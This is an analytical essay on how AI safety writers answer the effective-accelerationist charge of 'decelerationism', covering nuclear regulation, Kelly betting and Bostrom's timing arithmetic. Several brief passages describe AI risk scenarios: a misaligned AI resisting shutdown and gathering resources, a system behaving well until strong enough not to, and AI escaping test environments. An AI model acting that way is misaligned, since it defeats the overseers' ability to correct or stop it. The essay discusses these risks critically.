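# "Accelerationist about everything except AGI": how AI safety writers answer the charge of "decelerationism"

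## What e/acc means by "decel"

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want technology, above all AI, to be developed as fast as possible. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is their insult for anyone who wants to slow technology down. They aim it most often at people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Many of those people reject the word. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander are among those who answer that they want faster progress in most fields, but not in advanced AI.

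The exception is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The fear concerns both AGI and the superintelligence that might follow it, which would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a trained system and confirm what it will pursue. A system whose goals conflicted with human ones would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A superintelligent one might well succeed, and then nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The worry reached the industry's leaders in 2023. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March that year asked laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4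 for at least six months, and that in May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a risk of extinction.

### How the movement began

The pseudonymous account Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a May 2022 tweet that the account's owner later admitted was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its causes. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before starting Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI.

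Verdon and a still anonymous co-founder, bayeslord, described the origins in a Twitter audio conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen in early 2023, which survives as a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon recalled that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety researchers and other "hall monitors". For bayeslord the alarm came from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on civilisation's vulnerability to new technologies. In bayeslord's loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommended world government and a global panopticon. (Bostrom's argument was conditional: if some future invention makes mass destruction easy, only something of that kind could prevent it.)

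This history explains why "decel" has always been about control as well as speed. Verdon told Andreessen that slowing things down and seeking control over them are the same goal, because a person can steer a system from above only if it changes slowly and predictably.

### Growth as the goal, markets as the steering

Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they start from the claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. They see life, evolution and intelligence as successive refinements of this tendency. In their view, companies and states compete for resources in the same way, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence. They conclude that people should help the process along and follow what they call the "will of the universe".

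An earlier e/acc post, which Lex Fridman read aloud to Verdon on his podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), turns this into four aims: harness more energy (which "almost certainly means nuclear fission" in the short term), promote population and economic growth, create AGI, and spread beyond the Earth. The measure of success is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, and a Type II civilisation uses the Sun's whole output.

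For their case against regulation, Beff Jezos and bayeslord lean on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which ties the speed of adaptation to variance. A simple version takes one line of algebra. Let each type of company *i* hold a share *p_i* of the economy and grow at a constant rate *f_i*, and let *F* be the average growth rate, the sum of *p_i f_i*. The faster growers gain share at the rate *p_i*(*f_i* − *F*), so the average itself rises at the rate

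Σ *p_i f_i*(*f_i* − *F*) = Σ *p_i*(*f_i* − *F*)²,

which is the variance of the growth rates. If half the economy grows at 2% a year and half at 6%, the average starts at 4% and climbs by 0.04 percentage points a year. If regulation makes every company grow at 4%, the climb stops. Hence the e/acc slogan that variance is good, and hence the view that regulators, who try to make outcomes uniform, must slow adaptation even when they mean well.

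The algebra is sound, but it supports less than the founders claim. It shows how quickly fast growers come to dominate, regardless of what kind of growth it is or who is harmed by it, and it assumes that the population survives. A reader commenting on the original post pointed out a separate problem with moving from "the universe favours growth" to "we should favour growth". The reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. Even if the physics were correct, she would have no reason to accept the doctor's argument.

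Beff Jezos and bayeslord do not require this growth to be human. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms in order to reach the stars. Verdon gave a milder answer when Fridman asked whether AI might replace humanity. Verdon thought that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that the market would favour systems useful to humans, much as people turned wolves into dogs. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* sees this faith in markets as the real point of disagreement, because those who think markets will make AI safe on their own have little reason to fear it.

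Fridman then asked for a middle ground between stopping and going at full speed. Verdon replied that the market will provide the caution needed, since companies and consumers will not put money into things that harm them, and that customers will want independent auditors to certify reliability. When Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and bad-faith actors, Verdon answered that free speech and free information are the cure. This approach works fairly well for a faulty product when buyers find out and go elsewhere. It works less well when the harm falls on people who never bought anything, and least well when the harm happens only once.

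E/acc instead fears stagnation. In the Twitter conversation, Andreessen said that society's main problem since the 1970s has been too little change. On this view, politics without growth becomes a fight over a fixed stock of goods. Verdon saw the same slowdown in theoretical physics, and told Fridman that the options are "to grow or die". The existential risk Verdon takes most seriously is a small group of companies and officials having sole control of AI. Verdon declines to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, arguing that the system is too chaotic for such estimates. That position is in some tension with Verdon's confidence that the future will be "better and grander statistically".

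### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, gave these ideas their largest audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, describes a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and lists the names it has supposedly used, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and adds central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and the precautionary principle (roughly, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe), among many others. Beff Jezos and bayeslord come first in the closing list of the movement's "patron saints".

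The harshest accusation in it is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths a prevented AI would have prevented are, in Andreessen's words, "a form of murder". Murder ordinarily requires intent to kill, so the word is wrong, but the claim about lost lives deserves an answer. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Suppose AGI would end all of those deaths on arrival, which is an extremely generous assumption. A year's delay would then cause 60 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would prevent fewer deaths, the threshold would be lower.

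So the accusation holds only if AI poses almost no such risk, or if delay would do almost nothing to reduce it. Commenters in *What is up with e/acc* (2026), another LessWrong discussion, defend e/acc on these two grounds. One calls it the logical position for someone who thinks the risk is negligible. Another says someone who thinks the risk is high might still want to hurry if none of the proposed safety measures would lower it. Andreessen argues for neither premise in the manifesto.

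### Three charges in one word

"Decel" gets part of its force from its resemblance to degrowth, the view that rich economies should produce and consume less for ecological and social reasons. Degrowth has academic defenders, few of whom have much to do with AI safety, but e/acc's vocabulary merges the two groups. The newsletter Studio Dirt glosses "decels" as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers", and the notes to *Ep 76* of the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast, an interview with Verdon, present e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". One speaker in the Twitter conversation applied the word more broadly, to rich people who keep basic technology from poor countries, and The New Atlantis suggests that the typical decel in the tech industry would be a comfortable employee of a large company.

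Underneath the insult are three separate accusations, which need different evidence.

One meaning of "decel" is that safety advocates oppose growth as such. Verdon came close to saying this to Fridman when he described only two paths, which were to join the acceleration or to "decelerate and move back in the forest". Anyone can check this claim against what particular people have written and supported. It is true of degrowth advocates, more or less by definition, but false of someone who campaigns for more housing and power stations.

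Critics can also grant that safety advocates like growth and still accuse them of inconsistency. Safety advocates argue that a new technology might cause a catastrophe, that experts cannot rule it out, and that the burden of proof lies with the builders. Opponents of nuclear power made the same argument, and many AI safety writers now think those opponents did great damage. To answer the charge, safety advocates have to show a difference between reactors and AGI that justifies treating them differently, rather than just list the technologies they like.

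The remaining accusation is that rules written for dangerous AI would slow everything, even if nobody intended that. It can therefore apply to someone who sincerely supports every technology except AGI. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to control, so they suppress variety far beyond their target. Verdon adds that large AI companies welcome rules that only they can afford to meet. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a broader, related view, single-dial theory, which holds that politics can only speed up or slow down all progress together.

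### The nuclear precedent

Andreessen makes the boldest version of the nuclear comparison, claiming that opponents invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power, that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission", and that the same ideas will threaten fusion next. The first claim is doubtful, since historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern.

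American regulators did not ban new plants either. No federal law forbade them, though some states restricted them. California's restriction, passed in 1976, was to last until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. In February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal licensing body, approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The first entered commercial operation in July 2023, less than three months before Andreessen published the manifesto, and the second followed in April 2024.

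But Vogtle is awkward for both sides. Before Vogtle, the commission had not approved construction of a new reactor since 1978. The project finished about seven years late, and its cost rose from roughly $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Regulation accounts for only part of the delay and overrun. The builders also started before the design was complete and had trouble with factory-made modules, and Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, went bankrupt in 2017. There is still dispute over how much of the wider rise in American reactor costs comes from safety rules and how much from poor management and lost expertise.

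The nuclear precedent is stronger without the word "ban", because no official ever decides to end the industry. A safety regulator is blamed for accidents but not for power stations that never get built, so it has reason to keep adding requirements. Each one may look sensible, but together they can make a plant too expensive to attempt, especially when they change during construction. Utilities then burn coal and gas, whose pollution kills people every year without causing a memorable disaster. A commenter in the 2026 LessWrong discussion also complains that the campaigners reduced the risk of another Chernobyl but made global warming worse, and then would not accept that reactors had become safe. Applied to AI, the warning is that a temporary pause may have no natural end, because nobody can prove a system harmless to the satisfaction of those who fear it most.

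This is a serious argument about institutions, but it doesn't settle whether the dangers are alike. After a bad reactor accident contaminates a region, engineers study it and build the next reactor differently. People disagree about whether we could recover from an AGI accident in the same way.

### Who makes the charge now

People who use the e/acc label agree on less than the slogans suggest. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes it as a revival of an older enthusiasm for biotechnology, mind uploading and space travel, with a strong libertarian slant. One commenter in *What is up with e/acc* sorts the movement into three camps: a few who think humans deserve to be replaced, a group around Beff Jezos that shouts for acceleration at any cost because it makes a better meme, and a much larger group that might accept regulation of some future dangerous AI but sees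 current proposals as a power grab. The founders have said they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, and Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". The New Atlantis reports that an informal Twitter poll of e/acc followers split roughly evenly between left and right. Verdon also considers d/acc a fork of the movement, though it is the programme of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first.

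By 2026 the label had faded. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) describes the movement as mostly dead and rarely mentioned on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts, and a commenter on LessWrong recalls large London meetups that no longer take place. The opening post of *What is up with e/acc* says that the tenets are unclear and that everyone in AI safety already accepts the usual optimistic points, such as AI's promise for medicine.

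Critics still make the charge, but mostly in plainer language than "decel". Andreessen's firm reposted its 2023 podcast on the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on 1 January 2026. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That August, the leaders of Leading the Future, a political campaign group with a16z among its funders, warned of a powerful effort to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules across the country. In October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Vance, the Leading the Future leaders and Sacks all objected to what the rules would do, and Sacks also objected to who would profit from them. Their arguments did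 not depend on the claim that safety advocates oppose growth.

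## The safety reply: fast progress with one exception

Yudkowsky was arguing against regulators long before e/acc existed. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that his father thought modern regulation, had it existed a century earlier, would have banned cars to protect saddle makers. At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's answer to environmentalists who predicted famine and exhausted resources. He concluded that scientists and engineers had raised living standards, and that the people who opposed them were the sort who had once opposed smallpox vaccination. He had even less patience with people in the middle who solemnly observed that technology has risks as well as benefits, and suspected them of wanting to regulate it out of existence.

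The adult Yudkowsky kept most of this. The essay's main evidence concerns the US Food and Drug Administration, which kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, off the American market. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an estimate that the agency's slow approvals prevent 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs but cause at least 20,000 to 120,000 by holding back good ones, or 4 to 24 for each one prevented. The estimate omits drugs that nobody develops because approval costs too much, and including them would make the ratio worse. But one commenter pointed out that it also omits quack remedies that nobody submits because they would never pass. The figures therefore support speeding up approval more than abolishing it.

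Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 1997 or 1998, over molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. Fellow enthusiasts claimed that defending against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and talked about unbreakable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, that attackers had held the advantage since 1945, and that engineers couldn't even secure computer networks. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that a technology might end intelligent life on Earth.

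Yudkowsky's plan changed surprisingly little. He still wanted to rush AI, but now his reason was that it should arrive before nanotechnology. *Raised in Technophilia* presents this as a serious mistake. People still make a similar argument for hurrying, that we need AI soon to protect us from other dangers.

Yudkowsky's biography makes it hard to believe that he took up a love of technology to escape an insult that e/acc popularised fourteen years later, though it doesn't show that AGI is dangerous.

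Mowshowitz made a similar claim about the whole group in December 2023, writing that the people e/acc calls decels are mostly at or above the 95th percentile in their support for technology, and that nearly everyone worried about extinction from AI is at the 99th in support for nuclear power. These percentiles are not based on a survey. They describe a circle of writers and researchers, and what those people fund and campaign for would be better evidence. Plenty of others also want AI slowed, and Mowshowitz warned e/acc that its opponents outside Silicon Valley would no longer be libertarian technophiles who agreed with it about nearly everything else.

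### From one life to the whole species

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. On the book's website, they answer no to the question *Are you anti-technology?* They champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), human intelligence augmentation, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. If an invention endangers only customers who understand the risk, they would let those customers decide whether to use it.

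Yudkowsky and Soares even defend the burning of coal in London. They think industrialisation left the world better off, although the smoke gave people lung cancer, including people who had never agreed to breathe it. Few supporters of regulation would say this. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot object to AGI merely because it endangers bystanders, since coal killed many bystanders and they still approve of it.

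They object to the scope of the gamble. They distinguish between gambling with one's own life, with customers' lives, with bystanders' lives and with the human species. The last differs from the others in more than the number of deaths, because extinction leaves nobody to enjoy the benefits or fix the problem. Londoners who survived the smoke, by contrast, got richer, and Parliament eventually passed laws to clean the air.

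This gives safety advocates a principled reason to treat reactors and AGI differently. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to the accident's radiation could eventually die from it. That toll is terrible, but it is far short of extinction. Someone who believes that AGI could kill everyone, and that a reactor could not, can consistently want more reactors and no AGI.

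The belief still needs support, though. A person who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at one in a million can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about scope and see no reason for an exception. If scope alone justified an exception, radio would need one too, since a broadcast might conceivably attract hostile aliens. Many opponents of nuclear power also thought they were protecting the species, because they linked reactors to the spread of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the field is immature and the odds of winning are awful, and their disagreement with e/acc is mostly about these two claims.

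### Aaronson's analogy and Alexander's answer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew the nuclear comparison in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. He recalled that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but that by tying reactors up in bureaucracy and raising their cost, they increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels and helped cause climate change. He concluded that we should be humble about anyone's detailed forecast of AI, utopian or apocalyptic. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, so he argued that we should "hold our fire" until we learned more.

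Aaronson also put his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, at perhaps 2%. A commenter objected that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below about 30%, in which case Aaronson ought to have joined the people calling for a halt. Aaronson might accept a higher risk if AI brought cures for diseases as well as knowledge, but 2% is far below 30%.

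Alexander began a March 2023 reply by agreeing about nuclear power, and thought housing showed the same mistake because reviews meant to prevent harm had made homes unaffordable. Alexander argued that technology in general is a great bet, but that you should never stake everything on a bet, even a great one. Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world, in Alexander's view, would be staking everything.

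The argument comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake on a favourable bet that you can make over and over. Suppose you win with probability *p* and lose with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and a win pays *b* dollars for every dollar staked. If you stake a fraction *f* of your money, a win multiplies it by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In the long run your money grows fastest when *f* maximises the average logarithm of these multipliers:

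*p* log(1 + *bf*) + *q* log(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives

*f* = *p* − *q*/*b*.

At even odds *b* is 1, so with a 60% chance of winning you should stake 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of your money. As *On Kelly Betting* (2017) explains, the rule for even-money bets is to stake twice your edge over 50%. If you start with $1,000 and bet ten times, staking a fifth of your money each time, six wins and four losses leave you with about $1,223.

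If you instead stake everything each time, your average result is far better, about $6,192. But all of that average comes from the 0.6% of cases in which you win ten times in a row and end with $1,024,000. In the other 99.4%, you have nothing and can't bet again.

Since *q*/*b* is above zero whenever you might lose, the formula never recommends betting everything. Alexander compares petrol, refrigerants and medicines to partial bets. Some of them do harm, but society absorbs the loss, keeps inventing, and comes out well ahead over time. In the same analogy, AGI would be a bet of everything society has.

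### Where the betting analogy breaks down

Kelly's rule suits a gambler who values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same as the last, but other gamblers should bet differently. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson made this objection in the 1970s, arguing that no single strategy can maximise every possible utility function. A gambler who values a second million exactly as much as the first should stake everything every time and accept that they will almost certainly go broke. Several of Alexander's readers pointed this out, and the objection applied to his own example, since he had asked them to imagine such a person.

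The logarithm causes a different problem at the bottom of the scale. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction counts as zero, a strict follower of Kelly would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction for any prize. They couldn't choose between real policies, because every policy, including doing nothing, carries some chance of extinction.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year, if extinction has a value of zero instead of minus infinity. With fairly strong risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept a risk of about 0.0028%, or one in 36,000. With logarithmic utility the planner would accept a much higher risk, because the value of extra wealth can grow without limit. Alexander's argument also uses logarithmic utility, but it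 rules out the gamble because extinction there has a value of minus infinity.

Kelly also assumes a long series of bets, but humanity may get only one attempt at AGI. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and co-authors, makes a related argument that needs no particular utility function. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but the reasons for taking it will look just as good next time. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of having survived is about 37%, and it falls further with each new one. This is a fairly good description of a world that keeps training more and more powerful systems. But the paper applies the argument to genetically modified crops, so anyone who uses it for AGI has to explain why it shouldn't also apply to other technologies.

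Other readers of Alexander accepted the Kelly criterion for sizing bets but drew the opposite conclusion. They said AI research is a series of separate small bets, such as chess programs, image generators and ChatGPT, rather than one large one, and that a gambler who keeps winning should keep playing and stake more. That is good advice if bad outcomes are proportional to the stakes, so that small losses give warning of large ones. It would fail for a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well.

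Some critics added that refusing AI is itself the all-or-nothing bet, because it gives up whatever AI might do about disease, war or the climate. I think they are partly right. A later generation can reverse a decision not to build AGI, whereas extinction is permanent. But some losses during the delay would also be permanent, such as deaths from cancer that AGI might have prevented, or the collapse of a civilisation that destroyed itself some other way while it waited.

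Aaronson, who had been waiting for evidence, has since changed position a great deal. After a summer in which AI systems broke out of test environments and solved famous problems in mathematics, Aaronson judged that the evidence had arrived. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face. This change doesn't save the Kelly argument or alter the history of nuclear power.

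### An exception with an end date

Alexander doesn't want to do without AI forever. Later in 2023 he wrote that a future with no AI would probably be "short and grim", most likely because someone would use synthetic biology to kill everyone. If that didn't happen, he expected stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates. Without AI, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humanity would be dead or in a decline like Venezuela's within a century. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%.

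Alexander said this does not mean we should hurry, because short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers. The two percentages also measure different things, since a country can recover from troubles like Venezuela's. And 50% is pessimistic even among people who study such risks. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at about one in thirty.

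Still, anyone who shares Alexander's pessimism has to treat the AGI exception as a delay. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, once genetically engineered geniuses can help the world through the transition. If he is right, they favour human intelligence augmentation partly because they need it for that transition.

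### What waiting costs people now alive

Even if a delay ends well, some people die who would have lived without it. Under the break-even figure used to answer Andreessen's charge of murder, each year of delay has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, so a ten-year delay has to cut it by about 7.5 points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects a decade of research to halve it should therefore wait, since the risk would fall by 10 points. Someone who puts it at 2% should not wait ten years, at least for the sake of people now alive, because the risk is too small to fall by 7.5 points.

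Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction a serious academic subject, has worked through this trade-off in more detail. For Bostrom, building superintelligence resembles risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it they would age no further and live another 1,400. If the only choice is between now and never, launching now raises life expectancy as long as

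(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That allows a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

But developers could delay superintelligence without giving it up, and safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of the best waiting times, some of which are below.

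| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

(The yearly fall is relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%.) Behind the table is a simple condition. If people die at the yearly rate *m₀* before AGI and *m₁* after it, and the risk shrinks at the continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

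(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40 and *m₁* at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and under the formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

The result depends heavily on *m₀*, which looks too high. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but the wrong timing. It implies 200 million deaths in the first year, while the real figure is 60 million because most people now alive are decades from death. With the real rate of about 0.75%, the launch threshold falls to about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the optimal wait is then about eleven years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

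Bostrom also considers discounting the future by 3% a year, which lengthens many of the waits and, at a starting risk of 50% with no safety progress, changes "launch now" to "never". Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the waits, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose if a launch goes badly and the least time to wait for the risk to fall.

Progress in medicine matters more for the safety reply. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to put AGI off for 50 years, because fewer people would then die in those 50 years than now die in ten. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. But his reasoning gives people who want slower AGI a reason to want faster medicine too, since each success against ageing would reduce the number of deaths during a delay.

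Bostrom advises getting to AGI quickly, then pausing before deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers will learn most once they have the real system to test. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They think that the danger starts when someone builds a superintelligence, and that a pause for testing doesn't help if the system can escape during the tests.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. It counts only people alive today, and mostly their years of life, but people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström suspects, without polling to support it, that most people would think the question insane if they were offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance that AI kills them. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population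 to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. But the 170,000 people who die each day haven't consented to waiting either.

Bostrom concedes more about future generations. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he declines to defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. His best-known paper on the subject, from 2003, counts everyone who might ever live, and on that basis even very long delays can be worth it if they make extinction less likely.

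## Can AGI be slowed without slowing everything else?

The safety reply depends on governments holding back AGI while leaving other technologies alone. Many accelerationists doubt that the political process can be that selective.

### One dial or several

In June 2023 Mowshowitz tried to explain why two people he admired, Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, had answered warnings about AI with what he considered strangely poor arguments. He guessed that they pictured a single "Dial of Progress" for everything from energy to housing to AI. Turning it up means fewer restrictions and more prosperity, while turning it down slowly ruins civilisation. On this view a narrow exception for dangerous AI would be ideal, but public debate is too crude to produce one. Any warning about AI becomes an argument against progress, and the resulting rules protect established companies and hamper useful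 products without reducing the real danger. Someone who believes this should support progress everywhere, without worrying about whether each argument is accurate.

Mowshowitz saw the same thing in the Covid pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson suggested letting small groups deliberately infect themselves, in isolation, to reduce the total harm. Cowen linked Hanson to the Netherlands' weak lockdown. When Hanson protested that he had never proposed letting the virus spread unchecked, Cowen replied that his proposal would lead to that in practice, because governments can send only "a very blunt set of messages". Much of the pandemic became a fight between people who wanted to do more and people who wanted to return to normal. But policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings slowly improved, and Mowshowitz credited the people who kept supporting sensible versions of a rule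 and opposing silly ones.

He concluded that the dial "somewhat exists". If he controlled it, he would turn it up as far as he practically could, even though that would also speed up AI, because he expected a richer and more hopeful society to make better decisions about AI. He would rather have one dial for AI capabilities and another for everything else, because people would feel less need to gamble on AI if everything else were moving fast.

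So he offered accelerationists a trade. People worried about extinction would push harder for housing, energy, immigration and medical research, and might do more of their persuading in private, with AI labs and officials. Accelerationists would also put more effort into those fields, and would decline to discuss extinction in public rather than argue badly about it. But nobody can commit a whole movement to such a deal. One reader also warned that a mass movement against AI might form whatever the safety writers did.

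Another reader had proposed something similar that March, in response to Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown. They put the risk at about 1% and would accept restrictions only in return for vastly more funding for life extension and for research into raising human intelligence. Someone replied that virtually everyone working on alignment already wanted the life-extension funding. Safety researchers could therefore easily offer to support it, but they don't control medical budgets.

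The strongest evidence against the single-dial theory is that countries have slowed particular technologies before. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that nuclear power and genetic engineering both slowed without stopping the rest of technology. The European Union approved almost no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, while Europeans took up mobile phones and the internet. So a society can slow a single field, but it may choose the wrong one, as accelerationists think happened with nuclear power and genetic engineering.

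### If everything else is already blocked

Accelerationists also argue that AI is the only remaining way to make progress. A former medical student, replying to Mowshowitz, argued that regulation only ever tightens, because the argument for a new rule sounds better than the argument for removing an old one, and because the institutions that write the rules benefit from them. On this view, housing and research on ageing are stuck, but AI can still advance because countries compete over it and can copy each other's work. The former student also argued that a powerful enough system could run a hospital that actually tried to cure people.

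This argument is hard to reconcile with the single-dial theory, because if AI is advancing quickly while housing is stalled, the two are already moving at different speeds. Mowshowitz also disputed the argument's pessimism, replying that campaigners for more housing were having some success and that research on ageing was continuing.

Where the need for permission slows progress, more capable AI would not remove that need. A hospital run by AI would still need a licence, and a drug designed by AI would still need clinical trials. AI could help a great deal within the existing rules, for example by finding better drug candidates, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. But an AI that bypassed regulators would be close to what safety advocates fear.

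In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed shutting down every large training run in the world. He said he might make an exception for medicine by allowing AI trained solely on biology and biotechnology, if it learned nothing from internet text and couldn't talk or plan, but he would drop the exception if it complicated the ban. At the time, this distinction matched a real difference between systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from protein sequences and structures, and it can't hold a conversation or make a plan.

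General-purpose models have since moved into the same work. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and about 11% of the designs bound their targets. An inspector could still apply Yudkowsky's test, and these models would plainly fail it, since they learned from text and can talk and plan. In 2023 a government could have banned chatbots and kept most of what AI then offered to biology, but now it would also give up some of the protein design, though not all of it, because specialised models helped OpenAI supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

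Another weakness of the exemption is that a person could use a narrow biology model to design a pathogen, even though the model itself can't plot against people. Anyone who shares Alexander's fear of engineered pandemics would want controls on such models too.

### Growth that speeds up AI

Progress in other fields can also bring AGI closer. Training needs chips and electricity, and a growing economy supplies more of both, along with investors to pay for them. In September 2024 Constellation Energy agreed to restart an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the power to Microsoft for twenty years, to match the electricity its data centres use. Supporters of nuclear power who oppose AGI have to decide whether they support deals like this.

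Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, tentatively concluded that slower growth would improve the odds of "friendly AI", an older name for AI that is safe for humanity. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to the post, summarises his argument that safety research probably depends more on insights that build on one another than work on unfriendly AI does, so extra people and money speed it up less. Yudkowsky also expected unfriendly AI to gain more from computing power.

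A made-up example shows how a more productive economy could bring unfriendly AI before friendly AI. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work, which any number of teams can share, while friendly AI takes 15 years of steps that must be done one after another. If the economy supplies 50 units a year, unfriendly AI arrives after 20 years, five years after the safety researchers finish. If it supplies 100 units a year, unfriendly AI arrives after ten years, five years before they finish.

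One critic replied that the argument depended on many claims all being true, and put the chance of that below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even one that has already happened, such as a moon landing. Other readers thought that stagnation would make societies bitter and more willing to take risks. Mowshowitz later gave a similar reason for speeding up progress in general. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

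The assumption about safety research is also less plausible now. AI companies hope to speed up that research by having AI do much of it, though their plans are vague. If that happens, more computing power would speed up safety research as well as the dangerous work.

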